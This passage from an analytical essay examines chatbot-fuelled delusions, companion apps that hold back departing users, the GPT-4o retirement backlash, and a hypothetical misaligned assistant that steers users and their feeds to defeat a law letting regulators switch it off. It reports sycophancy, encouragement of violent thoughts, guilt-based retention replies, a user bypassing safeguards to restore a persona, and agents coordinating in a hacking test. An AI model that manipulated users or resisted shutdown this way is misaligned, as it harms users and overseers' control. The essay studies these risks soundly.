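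This agrees with what little is known about real users. Brooks came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering him but continued anyway. So did Eugene Torres, an accountant whose chatbot had led him to believe that he was trapped in a false universe.

Chandra and colleagues describe the ideal reasoner as a best case, arguing that people can't be expected to do better than perfect reasoning. That is true only of people who learn from nobody except the chatbot. The user in the model never talks to a friend, loses interest or looks anything up. She also only ever gets weak evidence, whereas in real life a single check can disprove a mathematical claim.

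The model also leaves out forgetting, so it better explains how a false belief can form than how it might end. If the chatbot stopped responding, its user would stay 99 percent confident forever. An honest source reporting random facts would need about 60, on average, to bring her back to 50 percent, because the misleading facts would cancel out most of the accurate ones. Gemini changed Brooks's mind with far less than that.

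### Chat logs and the number of cases

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined what chatbots wrote to 19 users who reported psychological harm. The logs contained 391,562 messages, so the researchers had an AI model label them for 28 features. On a sample of 560 labels, the model agreed with the researchers about as well as they agreed with one another.

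More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2 percent the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient. Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of their own messages. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

Conversations tended to go on for much longer after the user or the chatbot had expressed romantic interest or friendship. A chatbot can maintain a false belief only while the user keeps talking to it, so longer conversations give it more opportunity to do so. But this pattern doesn't show that expressing affection prolonged the conversations, since users who were already attached would have been more likely both to say so and to stay. One user helped maintain his own belief by having the chatbot write a text that would restore its personality despite the company's safeguards,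 then pasting it into one new conversation after another.

Moore and colleagues recruited people who believed that a chatbot had harmed them, many of them from a support group, and excluded logs with no sign of delusion. Their percentages therefore describe conversations that went wrong. Without logs from people who talked to chatbots just as much and came to no harm, nobody can say which features make a delusional spiral more likely.

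The available case counts are minimums, and there is no reliable way to estimate a rate from them. By late 2025, the Human Line Project, the support group that Brooks helps to run, had documented almost 300 cases. Chandra and colleagues cite reports linking serious cases to at least 14 deaths. Moore and colleagues mention a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed.

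The only figure for a whole platform is OpenAI's estimate, quoted by Santa Clara University, that 0.07 percent of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 of 800 million weekly users. But the estimate includes people whether or not the chatbot contributed to these signs. Roughly one person in 300 has schizophrenia, and many people with psychotic illnesses presumably use ChatGPT.

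The psychiatrist Keith Sakata described a dozen patients whose psychosis worsened during obsessive chatbot use, but he doesn't think AI caused it. Many of them had earlier mental illness, drug use or other risk factors, according to Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*, and he believes AI accelerates and intensifies what is already there. That seems right for Chail but is harder to apply to Brooks, unless he had a vulnerability that nobody had noticed in 47 years.

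### After people leave the chatbot

Psychiatrists have long known of delusions that two people share. University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis* notes that these often end only when the second person gets away from the first person's influence, as we would expect if continued reinforcement sustains the belief. But getting away from a chatbot can be difficult. The uncle of Human Line Project founder Etienne Brisson kept talking to his AI companion inside a psychiatric hospital, and it wrote to him that it would never leave him.

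James, a man from upstate New York, believed ChatGPT was alive and spent $900 on a computer to rescue it from OpenAI. He gave up the belief without anyone arguing with him, after he read about Brooks in the newspaper and recognized his own story within a few paragraphs. ChatGPT could have answered an objection to his beliefs, but the fact that it had told Brooks, a stranger in Toronto, much the same things was much harder to explain away. Comparing notes with other users may therefore be quite a strong defence, at least against a chatbot that tells everyone a similar story.

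It is hard to know what helped people who became seriously ill. Anthony Tan writes in Reboot's *Surviving AI Psychosis* that he recovered after sleep and medication in hospital, apart from nightmares and some flashbacks when a computer glitched. The clinical case report *You're Not Crazy* describes a woman whose delusions disappeared completely with hospital treatment. Her psychiatrist later stopped the antipsychotic and restarted a stimulant, and she resumed long conversations with ChatGPT. She found the newer model "much harder to manipulate", but she relapsed three months later, after a period of poor sleep. Any of these changes could have contributed.

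Some people remain attached to the chatbot after they stop believing it was sentient. Brisson's uncle now understands that his companion was never sentient, but Brisson told The Hustle that he thinks his uncle still wishes it had been real. Other members of the group still speak of their chatbot with reverence when they arrive, which upsets the relatives there. On a survey question about sentience, such people would count as fully recovered, even though they still feel some loyalty to the chatbot.

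The group tries to prevent relapse by imitating the constant availability that members miss. Volunteers are online at all hours, so someone who wants to talk at three in the morning can talk to a person. The group has about 400 members and holds four video meetings a week, which suggests that it takes many people to be as available as one chatbot. James values that these people disagree with him and don't answer instantly.

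The damage to people's lives often outlasts the belief. Joe Alary, who had thought he was helping to build an advanced "AI brain", said in The National's *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025) that the episode had cost him tens of thousands of dollars and cut him off from relatives and friends. A false belief may be harder to give up when other people share it. Brooks had only ChatGPT to support his mathematics, so he had no other reason to believe in it once he stopped trusting the chatbot. One user in Moore and colleagues' study tried to found a church on ideas he had developed with a chatbot. If he had gathered a congregation, a second opinion from Gemini might have done much less to change his mind.

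None of these accounts can show how many people recover. People who lost interest after a week have no reason to join a support group, nor do people who still believe and so see nothing to recover from. Jim, a Grok user described by the Pulitzer Center, had already recovered when he came across an article about the Human Line Project by chance. There could be thousands of people like him, or very few. OpenAI is better placed than any support group to find out. It can estimate how many users show signs of psychosis in one week, so it could also check how many of those users still show them six months later.

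## Companion apps and the withdrawal of GPT-4o

Allan Brooks stopped trusting ChatGPT after another chatbot told him that his mathematics was wrong. People who talk to a chatbot for company may never lose trust this way, because they don't depend on a claim that somebody can check. That could make them good subjects for studying whether continued conversation sustains persuasion. They might also be more likely to keep returning than the Italian adults who signed up to debate an AI every week, most of whom dropped out.

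Two large trials have tracked people's attachment to a chatbot over about a month. OpenAI has also twice withdrawn a model that some users loved, which gives some evidence of what people do when they lose one.

### Four weeks of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever the person liked.

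Most participants used the chatbot for about as long as the researchers had asked. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with little change over the four weeks, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. Those using the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those using text. After the first week, the average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

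People who used ChatGPT more ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so a bad month might have led someone both to use ChatGPT more and to feel lonelier. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness and socializing both fell slightly over the month, and either change could have come from the season.

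At equal amounts of use, people in the voice groups were slightly less dependent than those in the text group, though this advantage shrank among heavy users. The voices also made people talk for longer, so adjusting for time spent removes part of their effect and makes the comparison less reliable.

### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied a chatbot's warmth directly. Several of them work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal workings are open to researchers, and added a fixed pattern to its internal activity or subtracted it, which let them adjust its warmth by degrees. At the warm end, the chatbot joked, claimed feelings and experiences of its own and showed an interest in the person, while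 at the cold end it was formal and distant.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings of the dial. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, some about personal and emotional matters and the others about British policy. About 89 percent completed the study.

| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
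| How engaging people found it, first session | 11 points higher |
| How engaging people found it, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 points higher |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |
| Emotional health after the month | no difference (within 0.05 SD either way) |

On scales from 0 to 100, warm chatbots lost about 3 points of appeal over the month, while cold ones gained slightly more. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warm ones. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" becoming separate from "liking", as it can in addiction. However, most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose their chatbot, so part of it may have been a reaction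 to that loss.

About 23 percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the warm chatbot also talked about personal matters. The largest group, 45 percent, came to like and want the AI more, and 18 percent came to like and want it less.

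When the study ended, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 percent did. In a separate study, where people had talked to it only once, the odds of saying goodbye were half as high, which implies that about 28 percent did. Much of the goodbye-saying is therefore probably politeness. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so the month of conversation may not have caused the difference.

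These results are mixed evidence on whether an AI persuader can keep its users. People will eventually leave a persuader whose company they enjoy less, but enjoyment fell slowly, by 3 points in a month, and the wish for companionship rose anyway. The most engaging chatbots were only moderately warm, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to that level of warmth.

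Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations mostly made no difference. Even without that memory, people felt that a warm chatbot was more personalized than a cold one. Attachment may therefore depend more on how a chatbot talks than on the information it has about its user. This is consistent with the persuasion experiments, in which tailoring made messages slightly more persuasive.

The two trials' findings on personal conversation seem to conflict. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who discussed emotional matters relied on the AI 8.6 points more than those who discussed policy. Fang and colleagues found slightly less dependence among people with personal topics than among people who could talk about anything, but many in the second group may have chosen something personal.

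Kirk and colleagues took a chatbot away from about 2,000 people on a known date, as a test of recovery requires, but they report no later results. If they had asked the same people a month later whether they still missed it, they would have learned how quickly this sort of attachment fades.

### When the user says goodbye

Some companion apps try to stop people from leaving a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first examined whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, 12 to 23 percent included a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to have one. When users say goodbye, an app can tell that they are about to leave.

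The researchers then tested six popular apps by sending each one 200 goodbyes. Manipulative replies made up 59 percent on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.ai and 13.5 percent on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, sent none. The often-quoted average of 37 percent excludes Flourish. GPT-4o wrote the users' messages, and each goodbye came after only four exchanges. The figures therefore show how the apps respond to new users, and the apps might respond quite differently to someone who has paid for two years.

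De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 Americans chat with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and read one of six replies. In another experiment, 1,137 people saw one of the replies in an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed (seconds) | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
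|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 46 |
| There is one more thing it wants to say | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that it never got an answer | 55 | 60 |
| Asks whether the user is leaving already | 43 | 48 |
| Claims that it exists only for the user | 42 | 70 |

Guilt and force kept people a little longer but put them off the app. They also made people much more willing to warn others about it and more likely to think the company deserved to be sued. Curiosity kept people longest and had no measurable downside. It worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it didn't depend on a bond. People who stayed were not enjoying themselves more than those who got a neutral goodbye.

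A persuader who needs people to return tomorrow should therefore avoid the clinging replies. But the experiments give only a rough idea of how real users would behave. The participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and might have ignored the replies if they had needed to be somewhere. The researchers measured intention to quit in people who had seen only one exchange, in a fictional app. And all the replies together delayed people by about a minute, which is far from preventing them from leaving for good.

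### How OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, twice

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model flatter users.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that there was no transition period and old conversations with GPT-4o would open in GPT-5. People who returned to a companion could see all their past conversations with it but get replies from a different model.

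Thousands of users protested within hours of GPT-4o's withdrawal. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post, which received 10,000 upvotes, whose writer credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that a student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

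Altman gave in almost at once, announcing on 8 August that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o and that OpenAI would watch how many did (Willison). By 12 August, OpenAI had restored the model for all paying users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. He later admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*).

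Users who chose the restored GPT-4o sometimes got answers from another model. In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models mid-conversation when the subject was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. People who used GPT-4o as a confidant presumably cared most about those conversations.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that newer models now offered more warmth and control over tone, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Organizations with business or education accounts could keep using it inside custom chatbots until 3 April.

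Even 0.1 percent of the 800 million weekly users mentioned earlier would be 800,000 people, although fewer than 800 million use ChatGPT on any one day. The 0.1 percent figure understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, since free users had lost it in August. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could choose it.

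The great majority of people who had talked to GPT-4o for months did not choose it when they could. Some may have been attached and got over it, but most had probably never been attached. OpenAI could study this because free users lost the model for good six months before paying users did.

### What the protesters missed

Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27 percent expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, 13 percent described depending on it for work, and 6 percent did both. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". A businessperson who called GPT-4o a creative partner complained of a "huge blow to business".

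The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they describe a small and vocal group. They suggest that the way a company withdraws a model affects how users react. Among 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", about half demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15 percent of the posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. The sample of 31 is very small, and people who already think in terms of rights may also be more likely to use words like "forced". But resentment at being forced also turned many of the prisoners in China against their captors, and here it would work in favour of the AI, because the company used the force.

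Wu collected a much larger set, 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. An AI model sorted them, and the checks on its accuracy are unfinished, so the percentages are approximate. Around 40 percent of the posts that Wu could interpret gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. These were the most common, and a post could have two:

- trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship (37 percent)
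- the way it talked and the quality of its answers (31 percent)
- users' rights (29 percent)
- the lack of an equal replacement (28 percent)

Only 11 percent mentioned personalized help or a shared history, so these users, too, seem to have missed GPT-4o's manner more than the information it had about them. The title of *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of successive GPT models, contradicts the common complaint that the later models had lost their empathy. If that is right, some users may have missed a familiar voice, and no improvement in the replacement would have satisfied them.

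*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of reactions in different cultures, recommends changing models gradually, with the old and new ones available side by side for a while so that people can transfer their attachment. OpenAI roughly did this for paying users between August and February. Few people were still choosing GPT-4o by the end, as one would expect if users had transferred their attachment. But Wu found that posting peaked around the final retirement rather than in August. The months of overlap may have given less attached users time to move on and the others time to organize.

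### Where the users went

After February, the number of posts gradually declined, though some people were still posting at the end of March. The decline is weak evidence of recovery, because people also stop protesting when they lose hope or find what they wanted somewhere else.

Some users looked for alternatives. PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a new home* (2026) describes users advising one another on how to move a companion to another company's model, most often Anthropic's Claude. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports on people who tried to recreate the model themselves. Developers could still use a November 2024 version through OpenAI's paid API, but the later version closest to what ChatGPT users knew became unavailable there on 17 February.

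No one has counted how many users moved to other services. Only 2.3 percent of the posts in Wu's collection were mainly about alternatives, but the posts came from a hashtag for keeping GPT-4o, which people who had settled in with Claude were unlikely to use. Lai also found few accounts of moving in August. She explains that users thought of their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o, so they would have seen a copy on another service as somebody else. Users also had a good chance of getting the original back in August, but no longer did by February.

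In an earlier, similar case, when the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users tried to "reincarnate" their companion on another service, while others grieved as if it had died. Lai, who summarizes research on the shutdown, reports that users' reactions depended on what they thought the companion was. Those who thought of it as a personality that could run anywhere tried to move it.

Withdrawing a model therefore doesn't necessarily end the persuasion. If a user gives Claude a description of Rui, including Rui's opinions, Claude will continue the conversation from there, though it may portray Rui less faithfully and contradict things the old model said. The worst case for someone hoping that a belief will fade once the AI is gone is a user who rebuilds the AI at home, where no company can change or retire it.

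### Attachment without shared opinions

Users' attachment to GPT-4o doesn't show that it changed their opinions, since people can be devoted to a chatbot without changing how they vote. The studies of #keep4o didn't examine whether users had adopted the model's opinions, and a model known for agreeing with people would mostly have repeated their own opinions back to them.

Kirk and colleagues measured one belief, whether AI is conscious. After a month with a warm chatbot, people were 4.9 points more inclined to think AI really is conscious than after a month with a cold one, although most still thought it wasn't. The chatbot didn't need to argue for this, since talking about its feelings already suggests that it is conscious. In the study with a single conversation, the difference was 0.9 points and could easily have been chance.

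The researchers conclude that the shift takes repeated conversations. But people in the single-conversation study answered their final survey a month after talking to the AI, while the others had been talking to it all month. So one conversation might also have shifted people's belief for a week or two before the effect faded. Nobody knows how much of the 4.9-point shift remained a month after people stopped talking to the warm chatbot.

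Attachment could still help a persuader, because it brings people back and may make them trust what they hear. Researchers could measure this by having people's own companions argue for a policy and comparing the effect with that of an unfamiliar chatbot using the same arguments. Nobody has published such a test with long-standing users, so the idea that a companion influences opinions as a spouse does remains a reasonable guess.

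The protest is better evidence of loyalty than of persuasion. People campaigned for GPT-4o for months, averaging about ten posts per account, and some defended it against OpenAI. They weren't necessarily acting for GPT-4o's sake. When Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985, customers protested and got the old one back within three months, but they mostly just wanted the drink. Many #keep4o users also wanted a product they had paid for.

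But 12 percent of the posts that made a specific demand went further, raising the rights and welfare of people or of AI, including respect for the bonds between them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, and that this is itself a safety problem. GPT-4o had no known plan to stay in service, but an AI that did, for instance during an attempted takeover, could benefit from the same readiness to defend it.

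### Laws that interrupt the conversation

New York, California and China now regulate companion chatbots. New York's law took effect in November 2025, California's SB 243 in January 2026 and China's measures on human-like AI services on 15 July 2026. The entries for China follow the draft its internet regulator published in December 2025, so the final measures may differ in detail.

| | Reminders and breaks | Leaving |
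|---|---|---|
| New York | Tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours of continued use | No specific duty |
| California | Tell users it is an AI if they could mistake it for a person; remind known minors every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human | No specific duty |
| China (draft) | Remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use; remind them that it is an AI when they first use it, log in again or show signs of dependence | Provide an easy way out, don't hold users back, and stop when they ask; give notice before withdrawing the service |

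The number of people who use AI companions depends on whether general-purpose assistants count. In the survey before Kirk and colleagues' trial, a third of British adults had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year. Most of them had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, and far fewer had used a specialized companion app.

There seem to be no published evaluations of whether these rules work. From July 2027, California will require companies to report annually on how they deal with suicidal users, but not on whether users take breaks. The existing evidence comes from the trials and is not very encouraging about reminders.

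The time limits far exceed the amounts of use studied in the trials. Kirk and colleagues found growing attachment in people who talked for at most ten minutes a day, a twelfth of the time that would trigger China's reminder. On an average day, even the heaviest user in Fang and colleagues' trial would not have seen a reminder. The rules would reach heavy users like Brooks. New York's law would have given him up to about 100 notices over his 300 hours if it had been in force and had covered ChatGPT.

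The effect of the notices is less clear. Participants in both trials knew that they were talking to an AI, and some became attached anyway. Most attached users already know that their companion isn't human, so the notices wouldn't correct a mistake for them. They might help a minority who have begun to believe that the chatbot has feelings, but a companion could also explain the notice away, as Sarai did with its own admission to Chail that it was a robot.

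China's rule against holding back users who want to leave has better support, because people in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment left much sooner when the chatbot replied with a neutral goodbye. The rule should therefore work, provided that regulators can recognize the replies it bans. They would easily spot a chatbot that says it is grabbing the user's arm. "One more thing" was the most effective reply at keeping people in the conversation, but it would be harder to spot because it sounds like ordinary conversation.

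Breaks are also too short for the effects of persuasion to fade much. At the rate of fading in the one-month follow-ups, a whole day without the AI would remove only about 3 percent of an effect. Under all three sets of rules, an adult can also dismiss the reminder and keep talking.

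## A misaligned AI that runs people's assistants and feeds

The laws on companion chatbots rely on companies to program the reminders and on users being able to quit. A misaligned AI, one with aims its developers never intended, might try to get around both. It might win people over and keep them on its side by talking to them every day, though much of the worry about such an AI concerns hacking or force.

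Nobody has seen this happen. The version below doesn't need an AI with irresistible arguments.

1. A developer trains an assistant that behaves well in every test but has acquired an aim of its own, such as staying in operation.
2. Hundreds of millions of people use it for shopping, email and news. It does these jobs well, so they come to trust it.
3. A parliament debates a law that would let a regulator switch such systems off. The assistant argues against the law when users ask about it, and its news summaries dwell on the law's drawbacks.
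4. Some users come round. When one of them hears a good argument for the law from her sister, she asks the assistant about it and has an answer the same evening. The same AI runs her social media feed, which shows her fewer posts in favour of the law.
5. A few of these users write to their representatives, donate money or talk their friends round. The law fails by a few votes.
6. The assistant takes on more work. When an engineer discovers what it has been doing, many people don't believe her, and others don't want to lose an assistant that organizes half their lives.

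For the result to be hard to undo, the AI would need five things:

- contact with enough people
- conversations that touch on the matter
- few rival voices or rival AIs
- many copies that pursue the same aim
- protection from being switched off, possibly by the people it has persuaded

### Contact with enough people

ChatGPT gives one company regular contact with about a seventh of humanity. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) mentions "our collective 1.2B weekly users", and Altman used the same figure for ChatGPT on stage, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). But the figure doesn't distinguish someone who asks for one recipe a week from someone who talks to ChatGPT for hours every day.

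Far fewer people have an assistant that stays active when they aren't using it. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced Dots, agents that run continuously and take on ongoing responsibilities. It later extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that OpenAI had nothing specific to share when a journalist asked about free accounts. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI claimed over 50 million subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, or about one in eighteen.

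In the scenario, the same AI also runs people's feeds. OpenAI doesn't choose the posts that most people see on social media. Meta and Elon Musk's companies are closer to the scenario, since both have an assistant and a large social network. But their assistants and feeds may be separate systems, so a misaligned assistant would not automatically control the feed.

### Getting the subject to come up

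Kalla's covert chatbot could argue only when its users mentioned economic policy, but an agent like a Dot wouldn't have to wait for the user to bring up a topic. OpenAI describes Dots as proactive assistants that learn what matters to a user and look for ways to help before the user asks. People can phone them, some subscribers can text them, and OpenAI is working on letting them help during meetings.

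OpenAI's examples are practical tasks, such as noticing a rise in an internet bill or arranging a refund on a television. A Dot that brought up legislation in Congress while arranging a refund would stand out. It could do so less noticeably with a user who had asked for a daily news summary.

Existing safeguards mostly limit what an agent does to the outside world. Users approve every purchase, and a Dot's background research uses read-only connections, so it can't send messages without permission, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026). Neither restriction limits what a Dot tells its own user, which is all the persuasion in this scenario requires.

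A misaligned AI might also find it easier to change people's opinions about AI than their opinions about economic policy. Opinions about AI are the ones that matter if it aims to stay in service, and people who talk to an AI all day have many occasions to form them. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warm chatbots made people slightly more inclined to think that AI is conscious, without arguing for it.

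### Rival voices and rival AIs

Competition among developers is probably the best protection people have at the moment. A user who begins to doubt one assistant can ask another, as Allan Brooks did when he took his mathematics to Gemini. Digital Trends lists Meta's Muse, xAI's Grok Bots and Anthropic's Claude Cowork as other products that work in the background. Anthropic has since added Claude Duet, which Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter issue *AI #191* describes as the company's answer to Muse and Dots.

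It is less clear how many people would. OpenAI claimed that people spent four times as long on ChatGPT as on all other AI apps combined, which would be 80 percent of the total. It also claimed that they spent four times as long on ChatGPT as on the next-largest app. Both can be true only if the next-largest app accounts for nearly all the remaining time, so at least one figure is probably imprecise. Neither figure measures how many people use several assistants. Someone who spends almost all her time on ChatGPT may still ask Gemini when a question matters, and asking once can be enough.

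*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that rival AIs may not be in a position to catch each other's lies, even if they don't collude. That seems right for private conversations, because Claude can't see what ChatGPT told someone unless that person shares it. In the experiments where a second AI corrected false beliefs, it had the whole transcript.

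The same piece gives a reason to doubt that the truth will win out, which is that people have a poor record of changing their minds about something that many people they trust believe. But that problem arises only after the AI has persuaded most of the people around someone. Until then, a woman whose news the AI filters can still talk to her sister over lunch, and the AI can't filter what her sister tells her.

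### Many copies with one aim

Every conversation with a given model runs on a copy of the same trained network. If training has produced an unintended aim, all the copies are likely to share it, so the AI doesn't have to recruit and instruct two million agitators as the Soviet Communist Party did.

Today's chatbots mostly push people in different directions, though. A sycophantic assistant tells both a socialist and her conservative neighbour that they are right. That may harden both their views, but it doesn't build support for anything in particular. An AI trying to persuade everyone of the same thing has to disagree with many of its users and risk annoying them.

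The copies would also have to coordinate to change their story or concentrate on a few important people. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. So copies can coordinate when nobody intends them to, although about 500 of these did not take part. The agents were doing a test of hacking ability, so their cooperation is weak evidence of whether copies would cooperate to persuade people.

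A shared aim also makes an AI easier to catch, because users can compare notes, as James did when he read about Brooks. A researcher could ask the AI about the law from a thousand new accounts and compare the answers with its answers about similar laws. This would work unless the AI recognized the test accounts and treated them differently.

### Avoiding the off switch

After protests, OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, but it still retired the model six months later. Developers can also stop a model before release. Engadget cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over deceptive behaviour. No member of the public depended on that model yet, so nobody had much reason to defend it.

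Withdrawing an assistant that had managed people's bills and appointments for years would be much harder. Many users would object even if they had never adopted any of its opinions, and the company would lose their subscriptions. Usefulness might therefore protect a misaligned AI better than users' loyalty does. A competing agent that could do the same work would weaken that protection if users could move their records to it.

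Users can already delete their Dot, which according to Engadget is the only way to clear the context it has retained. Deleting it ends its contact with that user, but the copies that talk to everyone else keep running. Stopping them all requires a decision by the company or a government, and a misaligned AI would have the most reason to persuade the people who make that decision.

### How the result could become permanent

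In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), published before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, argued that AI could bring humanity to a point of no return before any system had aims of its own. He imagined feeds that keep getting better at guiding what people see, chatbots with millions of daily users that somebody retrains to promote an ideology, and a "coach" that reads a conversation and advises one person on how to persuade the other. He worried that if people used such tools on one another, society would reason worse and then handle more powerful AI badly. If he is right, the scenario does not require a misaligned AI, because a government or a company could decide what the tools promote.

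In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) considered what could happen after someone had gained control. Past regimes weakened because leaders died, successors had different values, or officials disobeyed. An institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do, could store its aims digitally, keep many copies, and check every new system against them. Finnveden and colleagues argued that such an institution could pursue the same aims for millions of years, assuming that most of the world's economic and military powers had agreed to set it up and had given it the means to defend itself.

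Persuasion could help obtain that agreement, and its effects would only have to last until the handover. If AI systems do the work of soldiers and officials, the institution no longer depends on what people think of it, so the AI would still be in charge even if everyone's enthusiasm had gone six months later. An effect that retains a third of its strength after one month is a weak basis for lifelong loyalty, but it might be enough to win a single vote.

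*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how beliefs could become stuck without any handover. An AI learns people's beliefs from what they write and repeats those beliefs to them. People treat its answers as further evidence and become more confident, and the AI then learns from what they write next.

A simplified version of the paper's model shows when this goes wrong. Suppose *N* people are trying to judge how risky a technology is. In each round, everyone makes one new observation and also asks the AI, which pools what all of them believed in the previous round. Let λ₁ be the weight that a person gives to the AI's answer, and λ₂ the weight that the AI gives to each person. A trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the influence of old evidence by

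*k* = *N* × λ₁ × λ₂.

If *k* is below 1, each echo is weaker than the one before. All but the latest observations end up with about the same weight, and mistakes average out. If *k* is above 1, each echo is stronger, so the earliest observations outweigh everything people learn later. With *k* = 1.5, an observation from the eleventh round ends up with less than 2 percent of the weight of one from the first. People become increasingly certain of whatever they thought at the start. Because *N* is part of the formula, an AI with a billion users could pass the threshold while giving each of them very little weight.

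The danger comes from mistakes that people share or that the AI introduces, and a misaligned AI could introduce one deliberately and let the loop amplify it. If a billion people made independent mistakes in the first round, their average would be very accurate, so the loop doesn't by itself make people wrong.

Whether such a belief would outlast the AI depends on how people form it. In the simplified version, they combine their own observations with the AI's latest answer in every round. The loop would then maintain the belief, and without the AI people would go back to relying on their own observations. If they instead carried their inflated confidence from one round to the next, they would still have it after the AI was gone.

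The model also assumes that people never realize they are hearing an echo. Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in real conversations with GPT models and found that the diversity of ideas dropped suddenly, and stayed lower, after OpenAI released new versions. That fits the hypothesis, but the drop could also have happened because the new versions attracted different users or encouraged different uses.

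### Why AI persuasion is hard to find outside experiments

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI was more persuasive than human experts who had chosen their own issues, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. Tadepalli looked for signs of such persuasion by AI in real politics and found none.

Tadepalli's main example is the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that spending on AI-generated advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million. Tadepalli says Republicans did about 90 percent of the spending and lost heavily. He reasons that effective AI messaging would have produced a late swing towards them that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

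This is decent evidence that AI-generated advertisements don't decide elections, though the Republicans might have lost by more without them. It is much weaker evidence about AI persuasion through conversation, because viewers couldn't talk with the advertisements. Many of the advertisements also altered real photographs or showed scenes too absurd to believe, according to CNA.

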